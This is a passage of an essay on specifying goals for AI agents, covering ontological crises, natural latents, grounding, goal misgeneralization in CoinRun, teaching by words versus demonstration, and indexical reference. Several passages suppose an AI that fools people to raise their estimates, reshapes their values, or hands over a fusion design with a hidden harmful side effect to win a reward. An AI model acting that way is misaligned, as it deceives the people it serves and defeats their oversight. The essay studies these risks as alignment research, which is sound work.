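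An agent can face the same difficulty with its own goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that understands classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature through the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model that predicts better, but in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The goal's definition no longer fits the agent's model, so the agent cannot tell which states satisfy the goal. Defining the goal by the agent's sense data would avoid this, since sense data stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects that solution because people care about changes in the environment, and an agent might manipulate a signal that only stands in for them.

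His tentative solution is a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one. If U is the agent's original scoring of states, the agent can score a new state s as U(φ(s)). The method searches for φ and a map in the other direction that let each model simulate the other as closely as possible, in both the results of actions and the agent's observations.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor four cells long and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, φ sent each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the new middle cell almost equally between the two old middle cells, so the agent's goal was still to stand at the right-hand end. This works because both models have the same two actions, left and right, and the same observations at each end.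 If the search could also swap left and right in the actions and observations, a mapping that reversed the corridor would fit equally well, for the same reason that a symmetry of the Othello board leaves every game legal.

Some concepts may have no counterpart in a better model. Wentworth's example is someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts, and Demski's is depression. People speak of depression as a hidden condition that causes a set of symptoms, but many psychologists think that the symptoms cause and reinforce one another, with no single underlying condition. Suppose an AI models all these links in detail and has no variable for depression. It should not aim to convince people that depression is cured. Nor should it simply adopt the cruder human model, because its own model would help it treat people better.

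Demski separates this mismatch from other problems that often accompany it. People can't examine a whole world, so it is unclear what their values imply about the parts they never consider. Their behaviour fits many combinations of values and errors, and choosing the simplest combination can give exactly the wrong values. An AI could also change people so that their values become easier to satisfy. An AI that avoided all of these problems might still lack the variable that people care about.

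Wentworth treats the mismatch as a problem of translating between two models. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case an AI should recognise the failure instead of using the best translation available. He suggests that an AI should rely on models that, by people's own standards, track what they care about. For example, a patient may trust a psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed they are more than their own, without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. The AI's estimate should correlate with the truth as people conceive of it, rather than with people's own estimate, which the AI could raise by fooling them. This seems to describe the aim correctly, but people would still have to judge which models to trust, and a human simulator is good at giving answers that people find trustworthy.

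### Variables that another model must determine

For some variables, a good translation provably exists. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two pieces of data, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them by different latent variables. A latent variable Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions. It must account for the whole correlation between the pieces of data, which they call mediation:

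P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

It must also be recoverable from either piece alone, which they call redundancy:

H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Here H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to state Λ to someone who already knows the data. In practice both conditions usually hold only approximately.

If a coin of unknown bias is tossed in two batches of 1,000, the batches are correlated, because 700 heads in the first means the second will probably contain about as many. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing more about the second batch from the first, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly. It meets the redundancy condition approximately, because either batch gives a good estimate of it. For example, if the bias is 70 per cent heads, a batch will usually contain between about 670 and 730 heads.

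*Approximately deterministic natural latents* applies the same reasoning to a die and shows that any other variable meeting both conditions carries approximately the same information about the rolls. Alice and Bob might write the bias in different notations, but if each uses a natural latent, either can work out the other's latent.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is more general because it only requires Bob's variable to account for the correlation between X₁ and X₂, not to be natural. If Alice's variable is natural, it is then a function of Bob's, whatever else Bob's contains. Her variable can be recovered from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so it is information they share. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must contain that information too.

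Conversely, only this kind of variable has this guarantee. Bob is free to use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because once he knows X₁, he can learn nothing more about it from X₂. If he does, Alice's variable can be a function of his only if it is recoverable from X₁. The same argument applies to X₂, and the two requirements together make up the redundancy condition.

The theorem allows for small errors. Suppose the coin's bias is equally likely to take any value, and Alice cares about which side came up more often in the first batch. Someone who has seen only the second batch can usually guess which side it was, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits (a fair toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit). The theorem guarantees that someone who knows only the bias has at most twice that uncertainty, or about 0.12 bits.

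The coin also shows why exact recovery is an unrealistic requirement. Nobody can determine the bias to ten decimal places from 1,000 tosses, but one can usually tell whether it is above or below a half, as *$500 bounty problem* discusses. The bounty was for a general proof that an approximately natural latent can always be replaced by one that the data nearly determine. Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, supplied a proof with the help of language models and the proof checker Lean, after an earlier proof had failed. It showed that the replacement's total error is at most 1,771 times the original's, and contributors soon reduced that factor to 96. Tests suggest that the true factor is about 2. With a factor of 96, an original error of 0.05 bits allows a replacement error of up to 4.8 bits, so the bound is too loose to be much use for a coin.

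Temperature is one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples of a natural latent. Once a gas has settled, any sizeable portion of it gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and if you know the temperature, the details of one portion tell you almost nothing more about those of a distant one. De Blanc's agent could therefore keep its goal after a quantum model replaces its model of atoms. If the quantum model predicts the same measurements on two portions of the gas, and its variables fully explain why those measurements agree, then those variables determine the temperature. Natural latents are more definite than Lewis's natural properties because one can calculate whether a variable qualifies.

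### What the theorem leaves out

Alice and Bob must make the same predictions, and being close in the usual sense is not enough. *Natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million bits. Alice is almost certain the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain the two are unrelated, but each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. By a standard measure, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart. But the whole message is an approximately natural latent for Alice, and an empty variable is one for Bob, so their latents differ by a million bits.

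It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Fifty bits of evidence is a lot, and some readers doubted in the post's discussion that a person and a language model would disagree in this way about everyday things. Still, the example shows that two agents can be close enough for a modest amount of evidence to convert one to the other's view, even though nothing in one's model translates into the other's.

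Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the data, and the division can determine which variable is natural. Suppose X₁ is a patient's chart and X₂ is the finding of a doctor who examined the patient without reading the chart. The two are related mainly through the patient's condition. Now suppose X₂ is a discharge letter that a clerk copied from the chart. The two documents are related through the entry in the chart, whether or not it is true, and one can recover the entry from either. The theorem would guarantee that an agent that learned only from such paperwork shares the variable "what the chart says" with anyone who makes the same predictions about the paperwork, but the guarantee would not cover any variable about the patient.

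Many pairs of data have no natural latent. If "well" means whatever the patient would call a decent life, a blood test may reveal very little about it, in which case redundancy fails for any division that puts the blood test on one side. Where the theorem does apply, it guarantees that a translation exists but gives no method for finding it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents, over which parts of the world.

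The result nonetheless narrows the gap Putnam left when he argued that fixing what words for observable things refer to does not fix what words for unobserved things refer to. If two agents agree about the observations and one has a natural latent over them, the other's explanation contains that latent even if that agent has no word for it.

### Whether naming a learned concept is enough

Some people think that language models have largely solved this problem by learning from human writing. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) mentions the view that learning a human language is the same as acquiring the concepts it expresses, and calls this view partly correct. Readers similarly told Wentworth that if a future AI understands very well what people mean by English words, a person could pick out the right variable in its model just by describing it in a sentence.

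Matthew Barnett makes a related argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He asks whether GPT-4's ability to follow directions and respect moral limits should have changed the minds of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. He argues that specifying human values has turned out to be easier than they suggested, because a model like GPT-4 already contains a reasonable approximation of those values that developers can consult. He does not accuse the researchers of predicting that AI would fail to understand human values.

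Wentworth replied to his readers that an AI has to do what people mean as well as know it. Suppose training rewards an AI whenever a person presses a button, and the person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. Even if the AI understands exactly what the person wants, it could hand over a design with a harmful side effect that the person won't notice until after pressing the button. The reader who had raised the point answered that this is a separate problem about motivation, and that finding the right variable is still useful.

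This distinction shows that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth says his main difference from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, is about concepts. He reads Yudkowsky as expecting AI to think in concepts utterly unlike human ones, at least where it matters, while Wentworth himself expects many concepts to be shared. Yudkowsky replied in the discussion of that piece that he has a separate worry. Even if the intended goal translates compactly into the AI's concepts, he doubts that current training methods can reliably make the AI pursue it. Wentworth agreed with him on this point.

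For everyday words, the evidence favours the view that models have learned human concepts, or something close to them. Present assistants can explain the difference between a patient who is healthy and one who is recorded as healthy, and can describe cases in which the record is wrong. But a human simulator would give the same answers. Models also do not always act on what they represent. Lepori and colleagues found that models encoded a hidden grid and still failed at tasks that depended on it.

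Naming the concept in an instruction is therefore enough only if training has connected instructions to the concept itself rather than to a prediction of what will satisfy the person giving them. An experimenter could test this by giving a model evidence that a patient is ill, along with a chart that lists the patient as healthy. The experimenter would intervene on the model's internal states to find which one represents the illness, then check whether the model's plan depends on that state or on the chart.

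## What a shared environment adds to a stated goal, and what it leaves open

To teach a new colleague what "well" means on a ward, a nurse takes him to a patient whose chart looks fine and points out the grey skin and slow answers. Both of them can look at the patient, and both will find out later if they were wrong. Many researchers think a learner needs a shared environment of this kind, although it does not have to be physical.

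### The case that words need a world

Some of the evidence comes from studies of joint attention in children. Joint attention means that two people attend to the same thing and each knows that the other does. In experiments published in the early 1990s, the psychologist Dare Baldwin let toddlers play with one toy while an experimenter looked into a bucket at another toy and named it. A child who linked the new word to the toy in view would have attached it to the wrong one. By about eighteen months, children checked where the experimenter was looking and later applied the word to the toy in the bucket. This is good evidence about how children learn words, but it doesn't show whether a different kind of learner would need joint attention.

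Yonatan Bisk and colleagues made the best-known version of the argument for machines in *Experience Grounds Language* (2020). They arranged the sources a system can learn from into five "world scopes": curated collections of text, the text of the internet, perception, action in an environment, and social interaction. In their view, text cannot replace the later scopes. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026), Ma and Narayanan interpret Bisk and colleagues as requiring a body, though it can be virtual.

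Others reach a similar view from planning. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed in 2022 that systems should predict an abstract description of what they will observe next if they take a given action. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) reports that LeCun contrasts "word models" with "world models" and argues that predicting tokens cannot produce the structured representations that planning needs. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li has made a related case for models of three-dimensional space.

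Dubois replies that a language model already is a world model of a restricted kind. A world model in his sense has states, actions and a rule for how actions change states. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the rule is to add the token to the text. This is correct but proves little, because this "world" consists of text. Dubois's better evidence is Othello-GPT's internal board, which represents more than text.

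David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward), made the version of this argument most relevant to goals. They argued in 2025 that agents should learn mainly from what happens when they act. A patient's recovery, for example, is a different kind of evidence from a rater's opinion of the treatment plan. They object that people usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, so training cannot reward a plan that is better than the judges realise. By the same reasoning, it may reward a plan that is worse than they realise.

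### Why a body is more than the argument requires

Ma and Narayanan accept that an agent needs an external world but deny that it needs a physical one. They define intelligence as four abilities: being motivated by goals, predicting, understanding causes and learning from experience. They argue that prediction does not need grounding, since language models predict text extremely well by statistics alone, but that the other three abilities do. An agent has to rank some states above others, and the patterns among symbols don't supply a ranking. It also has to act and see what changes. A digital environment with consistent rules can provide all of this.

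One example is a language model that runs on a server and can browse the internet, write files and build its own tools. A cooperative person gives it the goal of earning a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It could sell bug fixes or small programs, compare what each earns, and do more of whatever pays best.

The person in this example also transfers the money, passes checks meant to keep bots out and verifies identities online. So the example supports the claim that an agent does not need its own body, but the agent still depends on someone who has one. Ma and Narayanan also count human ratings as grounding, so an agent that tracked only its raters' beliefs could satisfy their definition.

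They concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in systems with bodies, and that sensory experience may be the only practical way to learn physical intuition. But this hardly matters for many goals. An agent told to delete the old backup needs to inspect a disk, which it can do without a body.

### What an environment supplies

An environment helps someone state a goal in at least three ways, and all three are available without a body:

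| | Hospital ward | Simulated room | Code repository with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples to point at | A patient who looks ill despite a normal chart | An object that the designer has placed in view | A file, a line or an earlier repair |
| Consequences that expose error | The fever returns | The agent lifts the wrong object and gets no reward | A test fails |
| Limits on what is possible | One patient cannot occupy two beds | Walls block the agent's path | The compiler rejects a call to a function that does not exist |

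Suppose a programmer asks an agent to "fix the date bug" in a repository where one function reads dates and another displays them. The instruction could refer to either function. If the programmer points to a display that shows 31 February, the agent has an example of the bug. If the agent changes the wrong function, the test that caught the bug still fails. If it writes a third function that nothing calls, the display doesn't change.

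Bender and Koller conceded that unit tests might give a learner some of the meaning of code. An agent can learn from a failed test that something is wrong, but not what the programmer meant. An agent that makes the function return the right answer only for the one date in the test will pass, and so will an agent that repairs the function.

The three settings also differ in how much harm an error can do, and a system can learn from consequences most freely where they are least serious. A programmer can usually undo a change to the code, and a simulator can be restarted, but the death of a patient on a ward can't be reversed.

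Consequences also do not help an agent that does not adjust to them. DeepMind (2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order and can learn the order by watching an expert. It did well during training. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent had learned to follow its companion, so it followed the anti-expert and collected penalties, even though it could observe them.

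### Pointing without words

Philosophers have long doubted that ostension, which is fixing a word's meaning by pointing at an example, can work by itself. W. V. Quine imagined a linguist studying an untranslated language. A rabbit runs past and a local says "gavagai". The linguist will probably write down "rabbit", but the word might mean "undetached rabbit part", or a brief stage in the life of a rabbit. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit parts and rabbit stages, so pointing at more rabbits does not show which meaning is correct.

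To ask whether this gavagai is the same one as that, the linguist would need to know which local expression means "the same". Quine argued that a different translation of that expression could compensate for a different translation of "gavagai". This resembles Putnam's shuffling of cats and dogs, except that in Quine's case the linguist can see the animal.

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that pointing at something can fail to explain a word if the learner doesn't know what kind of thing the speaker is pointing at. Someone who points at two nuts and says "That is called 'two'" may leave the learner thinking that "two" is the name of this group of nuts. The speaker can say "This *number* is called 'two'", but then the learner has to know what a number is. Similarly, showing someone the king in a chess set explains what the piece is only if the person already knows something about games.

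Of these two problems, Quine's matters less to someone giving instructions. An agent that takes "rabbit" to mean "undetached rabbit part" will still fetch a rabbit when asked for one, so Quine's alternatives rarely change what it does. But a learner who takes "two" to name some nuts will misunderstand a request for two apples. Another example can expose this mistake, if the speaker thinks to give one.

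### The agent that ran past the coin

A reward in reinforcement learning closely resembles pointing, because it marks a situation as good without indicating what was good about it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. In every training level, the coin was at the right end, next to a wall.

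When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout training, but getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same points in every training level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, and their definition separates it from plain incompetence. They compare two probabilities for the path that an agent takes. One, p_agt, is the chance of that path if it came from something pursuing a goal, averaged over possible goals. The other, p_dev, is the chance of the path if it came from a device with no goal. An agent has learned the wrong goal if it earns little reward and

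p_agt(path) > p_dev(path)

In a small grid, the calculation gave a probability of more than 0.999 that a path leading efficiently to the target's former location belonged to a goal-directed agent. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that got stuck after starting from an unfamiliar square.

The researchers then tried to find out which wrong goal the CoinRun agent had learned. It might have been heading for the wall, so they made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through and kept going right. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and adding a coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. Training on the same reward had therefore led the part that chooses actions to favor moving right and the critic to value being near the wall, and neither had learned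 to value the coin.

Success rates can make an agent with the wrong goal look like one that is mediocre at pursuing the right goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. An agent running right often hits the coin by accident, so the trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

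A little variety in training made a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. If an agent that ignores the coin hits it by accident in about 55 per cent of those levels, it collects

0.98 + 0.02 × 0.55 = 0.991

of all the coins it could have. So training needed less than a one per cent difference in reward to favour the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that replicated the experiment, found that spreading the coin over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

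But how much variety is enough depends on the task. In a maze game where the agent had to reach some cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location no longer matched the cheese's exact position.

Another maze rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow line. When the researchers then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. This is hard to call a mistake, because even a million training levels of the same kind would not have shown whether the line mattered for its colour or its shape.

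An agent might reduce such errors by asking for help when it is uncertain. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, reports that this mostly works, with substantial weaknesses. Asking for help depends on the agent noticing that something is unclear, and a level with the coin in the middle may look ordinary to an agent that has never needed to look for the coin.

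### Showing compared with telling

The word "line" would settle the maze problem for an agent that understands the word. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, compared words with examples directly by having people teach one another a game. In each of ten rounds, a learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points each. The learner saw the objects' shapes and colours but not their values. All teachers saw the values, and some also saw the shapes and colours. After each round, the teacher either sent chat messages or played the round again while the learner watched.

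| Condition | Average final score |
|---|---|
| No teacher, player sees the values | 168 |
| No teacher, player sees only shapes and colours | 59 |
| Chat, teacher sees shapes and colours | 100 |
| Chat, teacher does not | 59 |
| Demonstration, teacher sees shapes and colours | 98 |
| Demonstration, teacher does not | 105 |

The 164 pairs presumably all used "pink" for the same colour, so their words referred to the same things. Even so, learners who received messages from teachers who could not see the colours did no better on average than learners with no teacher. These teachers referred instead to the layout and the learner's earlier moves, with messages such as "first one was -7". Demonstrations were no less effective when teachers could not see the colours, because a teacher can collect valuable objects without knowing what they look like to someone else.

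This is strong evidence that a shared view helps people convey goals. The teachers did not know which words applied, but every participant's words presumably referred, so the evidence has little to do with whether words refer.

The first study used a single rule, but *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) varied how complicated the rule was. There were eight kinds of object, each blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, and a rule determined which kinds were good. Afterwards the learners judged whether each kind was good or bad. Across 208 teacher-learner pairs, language conveyed the rules more accurately than demonstration, and its advantage grew as the rules became more complicated. Learners who had only watched tended to infer a simpler rule. For instance, if the teacher had collected mostly triangles, a learner might conclude that all triangles, and only triangles,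 were good.

A second experiment with 284 pairs hid the shapes, colours and fill from some teachers. This again badly impaired teaching by language but not by demonstration. About three quarters of the demonstrations earned the highest score possible in that round. Most teachers therefore just played well, which they found easy, and left learners with the hard task of working out why.

Learners in both studies could not reply. If they could have, some of the teachers who could not see the colours might have done better by asking what the good objects looked like. The results therefore probably exaggerate how poorly language works when two people see different things.

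### Words that say which part of an example matters

Combining examples with words ought to work better than using either alone, because examples leave open what matters and words can state it. A sentence can also say much more than a reward, which is a single number, but replacing rewards with instructions would not necessarily prevent mislearned goals. Adding the words "get the coin" to every level of CoinRun would not help an agent that learns the words only from the game, because the phrase, like the coin, would accompany every run to the right. The agent needs some other source to learn the difference between a coin and the end of a level.

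A language model can be that source. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm how people wanted it to hand over a mug of coffee. A person might want the mug to stay close to or away from the table, the laptop, their body or their face, or might care how it tilts. Each of these five features can count positively, negatively or not at all, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences, excluding the case where nothing matters.

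The IRL in the title is inverse reinforcement learning, the method to which LaCroix objected that many rewards explain the same behaviour. Here, a path that curves around the laptop may also happen to pass close to the person. Hwang and colleagues gave a language model the instruction, for example "Stay away from the laptop", and asked it which of 19 numbers describing the scene were relevant. They then added a penalty to the training:

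L_mask = Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

Here s is the state of the scene, r(s) is the learned reward, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with random noise added to its jth number. The value mⱼ is 1 if the language model labels that number relevant and 0 otherwise. If the instruction mentions only the laptop, a reward that changes with the person's position increases the penalty. The robot learns how to move from the demonstration and uses the instruction to determine what to ignore.

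This method picked the better of two paths up to 15 per cent more often than an earlier method and needed up to 4.7 times less data. When the instructions were vague, such as "Stay away", a language model first used the demonstration to guess the missing word, and the method's advantage was 21.4 per cent. On a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, the gap between the paths it selected and the best available ones was 44.8 per cent smaller than the earlier method's.

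The earlier method also received the instructions, so the experiment compares two ways of using words and does not measure what words add to demonstrations. Its most interesting result for the question of reference is that a model could use general knowledge, most of it presumably learned from text, to pick out the relevant part of a physical scene. The experimenters made this easier by describing the scene as a labelled list, so the model did not have to find the laptop in a camera image.

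Words can also come from the environment. McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2023) extended BabyAI, a simulated grid world, to automatically generate comments on what had happened and whether the agent had met its goal. Agents trained with these comments did better, even when the comments replaced the description of the goal. The comments depend on what the agent did, unlike a goal description, which stays the same whether the agent succeeds or fails.

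### How often language does the work claimed for it

A robot that follows instructions may succeed because of its cameras, its motor control or the amount of its training data. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how well 105 papers on such agents separated the effect of language from these other factors.

| What the papers reported | Share of the 105 papers |
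|---|---|
| A test of how behaviour changes when the language-derived part changes | 92.4% |
| A check of that part against the agent's surroundings | 72.4% |
| A matched comparison that isolates the claimed role of language from its main rival explanation | 81.0% |
| An observed outcome that led to a revision and changed a later attempt | 28.6% |

The 81 per cent is higher than a sceptic might expect. It means that most of the papers had evidence for the particular job they assigned to language, but not that language explained the robot's overall success. In a system called CogACT, for example, the success rate changed substantially when researchers changed only the part that produces movements and kept the vision and language model fixed.

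The 28.6 per cent figure matters more for the argument that environments expose error. All the agents had an environment, but fewer than a third of the papers documented an outcome that changed what the agent did next, and even those did not necessarily show that the next attempt went better. Guo and colleagues mention Statler, a system that keeps a written record of the state of the world. Statler may update the record with an action's intended result without checking that the action succeeded, so the record can be false even though it is easy to inspect.

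The percentages describe these papers, not the whole field, because Guo and colleagues chose papers in which they could trace a path from language to behaviour. One of them led the coding of the papers, and a check may be missing from a paper for reasons unrelated to how its agent works.

### What a simulator fixes

Simulators are useful because the speaker and the agent can both refer to one exact state. A designer can also deliberately break a misleading correlation, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. On a simulated ward, the designer could, without harming anyone, include many patients whose charts are wrong.

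*Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an agent trained in a simulated room of everyday objects, using commands that a program generated from templates. Agents trained only this way did poorly when people typed instructions in their own words. When combined with a language model, the agent followed such instructions well above chance, and on two tasks it did as well as people new to the game. Roughly, the simulated room tied some phrases to objects and actions, and the language model connected people's own wording to those phrases. This is close to Harnad's proposal that most words can get their grounding through a few others.

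But the tests also took place in the simulated room. As Guo and colleagues point out, tests in a simulator can show whether an agent respects the constraints that the simulator's designers modelled, but not whether it will cope with the real world.

Goals that depend on human values raise a further difficulty. A programmer can define a simulated coin completely, because nothing about that coin exists outside the program. But to simulate a ward where the agent must keep patients well, the programmer has to write a formula for "well". If the formula combines temperature, pulse and pain, a perfectly trained agent will learn exactly that combination. The speaker and the agent can then agree about every simulated patient and both be wrong about a real one. Using a simulator therefore shifts the task of specifying the goal from the person who gives the instruction to the person who wrote the simulator.

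Designers can also vary only what they think of varying. Langosco and colleagues knew where to move the coin because they had put it at the end of the level themselves. On a real ward, nobody arranges the connections between being well, having a tidy chart and going home early, and a simulator may reproduce them without its designers noticing.

### Necessary, sufficient or cheaper

Some stated goals don't need a shared environment. A request to shorten a paragraph or prove a theorem can contain everything it refers to. But the right response to a request to delete the old backup depends on what is on the disk today. The agent can still get this information as text, such as a list of files that changes when the disk changes. A training corpus doesn't change in this way, so the agent needs a current connection to the disk but doesn't need to see it through a camera.

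The need for a connection to a shared environment does not show that words learned from text have no referents. Izzy, the imaginary man who knows other people only through text on a screen, would also need the list of files to delete the right one.

A shared environment is also not enough unless something selects the right feature of it. CoinRun provided many examples, consequences and limits, but its agent still learned to run to the right rather than to get the coin. Words, varied examples or a learner's own preference for one feature over another can select the right feature. Together with an environment, these can be enough for a goal like getting the coin, where a program can check the result. For a goal like keeping a patient well, they are enough only if somebody can recognise when the chart doesn't match the patient's actual condition.

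The third claim, that an environment makes goals easier to specify, has the best support, but it matters whose effort is counted. Dubois estimates that about 10⁹ recorded examples of an action and its result are available for training, compared with about 10¹³ tokens of text, so experience is roughly ten thousand times scarcer. *Goal representations for instruction following* (He and Myers, 2023) describes a similar trade-off in robotics. People find it easy to state a task in words, but training a robot to imitate experts from verbal instructions requires someone to describe every recorded movement. Training it to reach a specified goal state works better in general manipulation tasks, but is less convenient for the person instructing it.

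A shared environment can let the speaker say much less. In the 2020 teaching game, a teacher who could see what the learner saw could type "pink is high positive" and be understood in every later round. In the 2023 version, one of the teachers who could not see the colours typed out the value of every object on the screen ten times.

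## Finding the particular thing an instruction is about

"Pink is high positive" is about a kind of object, and a learner can apply it to any pink thing. "Delete the old backup" is about one particular file, which an agent still has to find even if it knows what backups are. The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in his 1959 book *Individuals* that a description, however detailed, can never be enough by itself to identify a particular thing.

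### Why a longer description is not enough

Suppose someone describes a room down to the last scratch on the table. Another room exactly like it could exist elsewhere in the universe, and the description would fit that one too. More detail doesn't help, because the duplicate has the same detail. (Strawson's duplicate matches in every respect, unlike the liquid on Twin Earth.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* explains that Strawson's solution starts from things that speaker and hearer both perceive. They can pick out the page in front of them, then identify a person they have never met as the author of this page, however many identical pages exist elsewhere. Dates work similarly, since 1603 is a certain number of years before now. Bayne (2005), in *Strawson and the "Space" of Sound*, quotes Strawson's claim that a shared reference point and shared directions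 are enough, in principle, to give everything else in space and time a unique description.

Without such a link, a hearer can identify things only within a story. Strawson's example is a speaker who says that a man and a boy were standing by a fountain, and that the man had a drink. The hearer knows that the man drank and the boy didn't, but could not go and find the man. Strawson thought the story still has some connection to the hearer's surroundings, because the hearer knows who is telling it. An agent that receives only text has a similar starting point, because it received a particular message at a particular time over a particular connection. The phrase "the disk on the machine that sent this message" can therefore single out one disk among any number of copies, as long as the system keeps track of where its messages come from.

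Some descriptions seem to be exceptions to the argument because at most one thing can fit them. "The first dog born at sea" is an example, and it doesn't mention the speaker's place or time. According to Bayne, Strawson replied that people who couldn't relate this dog to their own place and time would have only general probability as a reason to think that such a dog existed. Adding detail to the description would make a second match less likely, but it would also make it more likely that nothing matches. This reply concerns what people can know, and the phrase might still fit exactly one dog. But an agent that has to fetch the dog also needs a way to reach it from where the agent is.

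Exact duplicates are routine in computing. A cloned disk has the same files as the original, with the same names and often the same identifying number, and engineers may set up a test system by copying the live one. A description of the contents then can't distinguish the copy from the original. An agent can tell them apart by how it reaches them, for instance by network address, but even an address may depend on where it is used. On most computers, "localhost" refers to whichever machine the command is running on.

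### "I", "here" and "now"

"Localhost" behaves like an indexical, which *Indexicals and Demonstratives* (Perry, 1997) defines as a word whose designation shifts with the speaker, time and place. *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry, 1979) argues that no description can replace such words when we explain why someone acts.

John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Perry's belief that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess was true all along, but he stopped walking only when he realised that he was that shopper. Believing "John Perry is making a mess" would explain why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which again uses the indexical "I".

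Longer descriptions have the same problem, and they can also be false. He might have thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, forgetting that he had shaved and gone to a different shop. He would then be wrong that such a philosopher was making a mess, but right that he himself was making one.

In another of Perry's examples, which bears more directly on learning from text, two lost campers trust the same guidebook but disagree about where they are. They could still believe exactly the same sentences in the book. Similarly, a model could accept every true sentence in a data centre's documentation and still not know which server it was running on.

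The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever dismissed the whole topic as an illusion in their 2013 book *The Inessential Indexical*. One of their arguments is that ordinary names produce the same pattern. Lois Lane may run towards Superman and ignore Clark Kent, although they are the same man, and nobody concludes that "Superman" is a special kind of word. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry maintains that there are, in the sense he originally meant, and *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* calls his reply to Cappelen and Dever devastating.

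An engineer can leave that dispute open, because on either view the campers lack something that the guidebook doesn't contain. The missing element need not be a belief. A robot closes its own gripper because its controller is wired to that gripper, and a delete command acts on whichever machine the agent is connected to. Neither requires the agent to represent anything as "mine" or "here". This is safe only while the agent is connected to the device that the person giving instructions thinks it is.

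### Three cups

Suppose a speaker says "Bring me the cup" in a room with three cups. A white one is on the speaker's desk, and a blue one and a red one are on a shelf. If each is equally likely to be the one the speaker means, the agent lacks log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information (a fair coin toss gives 1 bit). The table shows how different events would reduce the missing information, with each row starting from all three cups.

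| What happens | Cups still possible | Bits gained | Bits still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sees that the speaker already has the white cup | Blue, red | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| The speaker points at the blue cup | Blue | 1.58 | 0 |
| The agent asks "The blue one?" and hears "No" | White, red | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| The agent asks "Which colour?" and hears "Blue" | Blue | 1.58 | 0 |

Asking "The blue one?" gains 0.92 bits on average, because the answer identifies the cup one time in three. The agent could ask either question in text, but it first needs to know that there is more than one cup. Once it knows that, a few typed words can identify the right cup in place of pointing.

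Asking isn't always worth the trouble. If the speaker wants the white cup nine times out of ten and each of the others one time in twenty, only 0.57 bits are missing and a guess fails one time in ten. Let p be the chance that the best guess is wrong, L the cost of a wrong guess and q the cost of a question that would settle the matter. Then asking pays when

q < p × L

An agent asked to fetch a cup may sensibly guess which one is meant, because a mistake only means a second trip to the shelf. If a mistake could damage a live database, the agent should ask, even when its guess is just as likely to be right.

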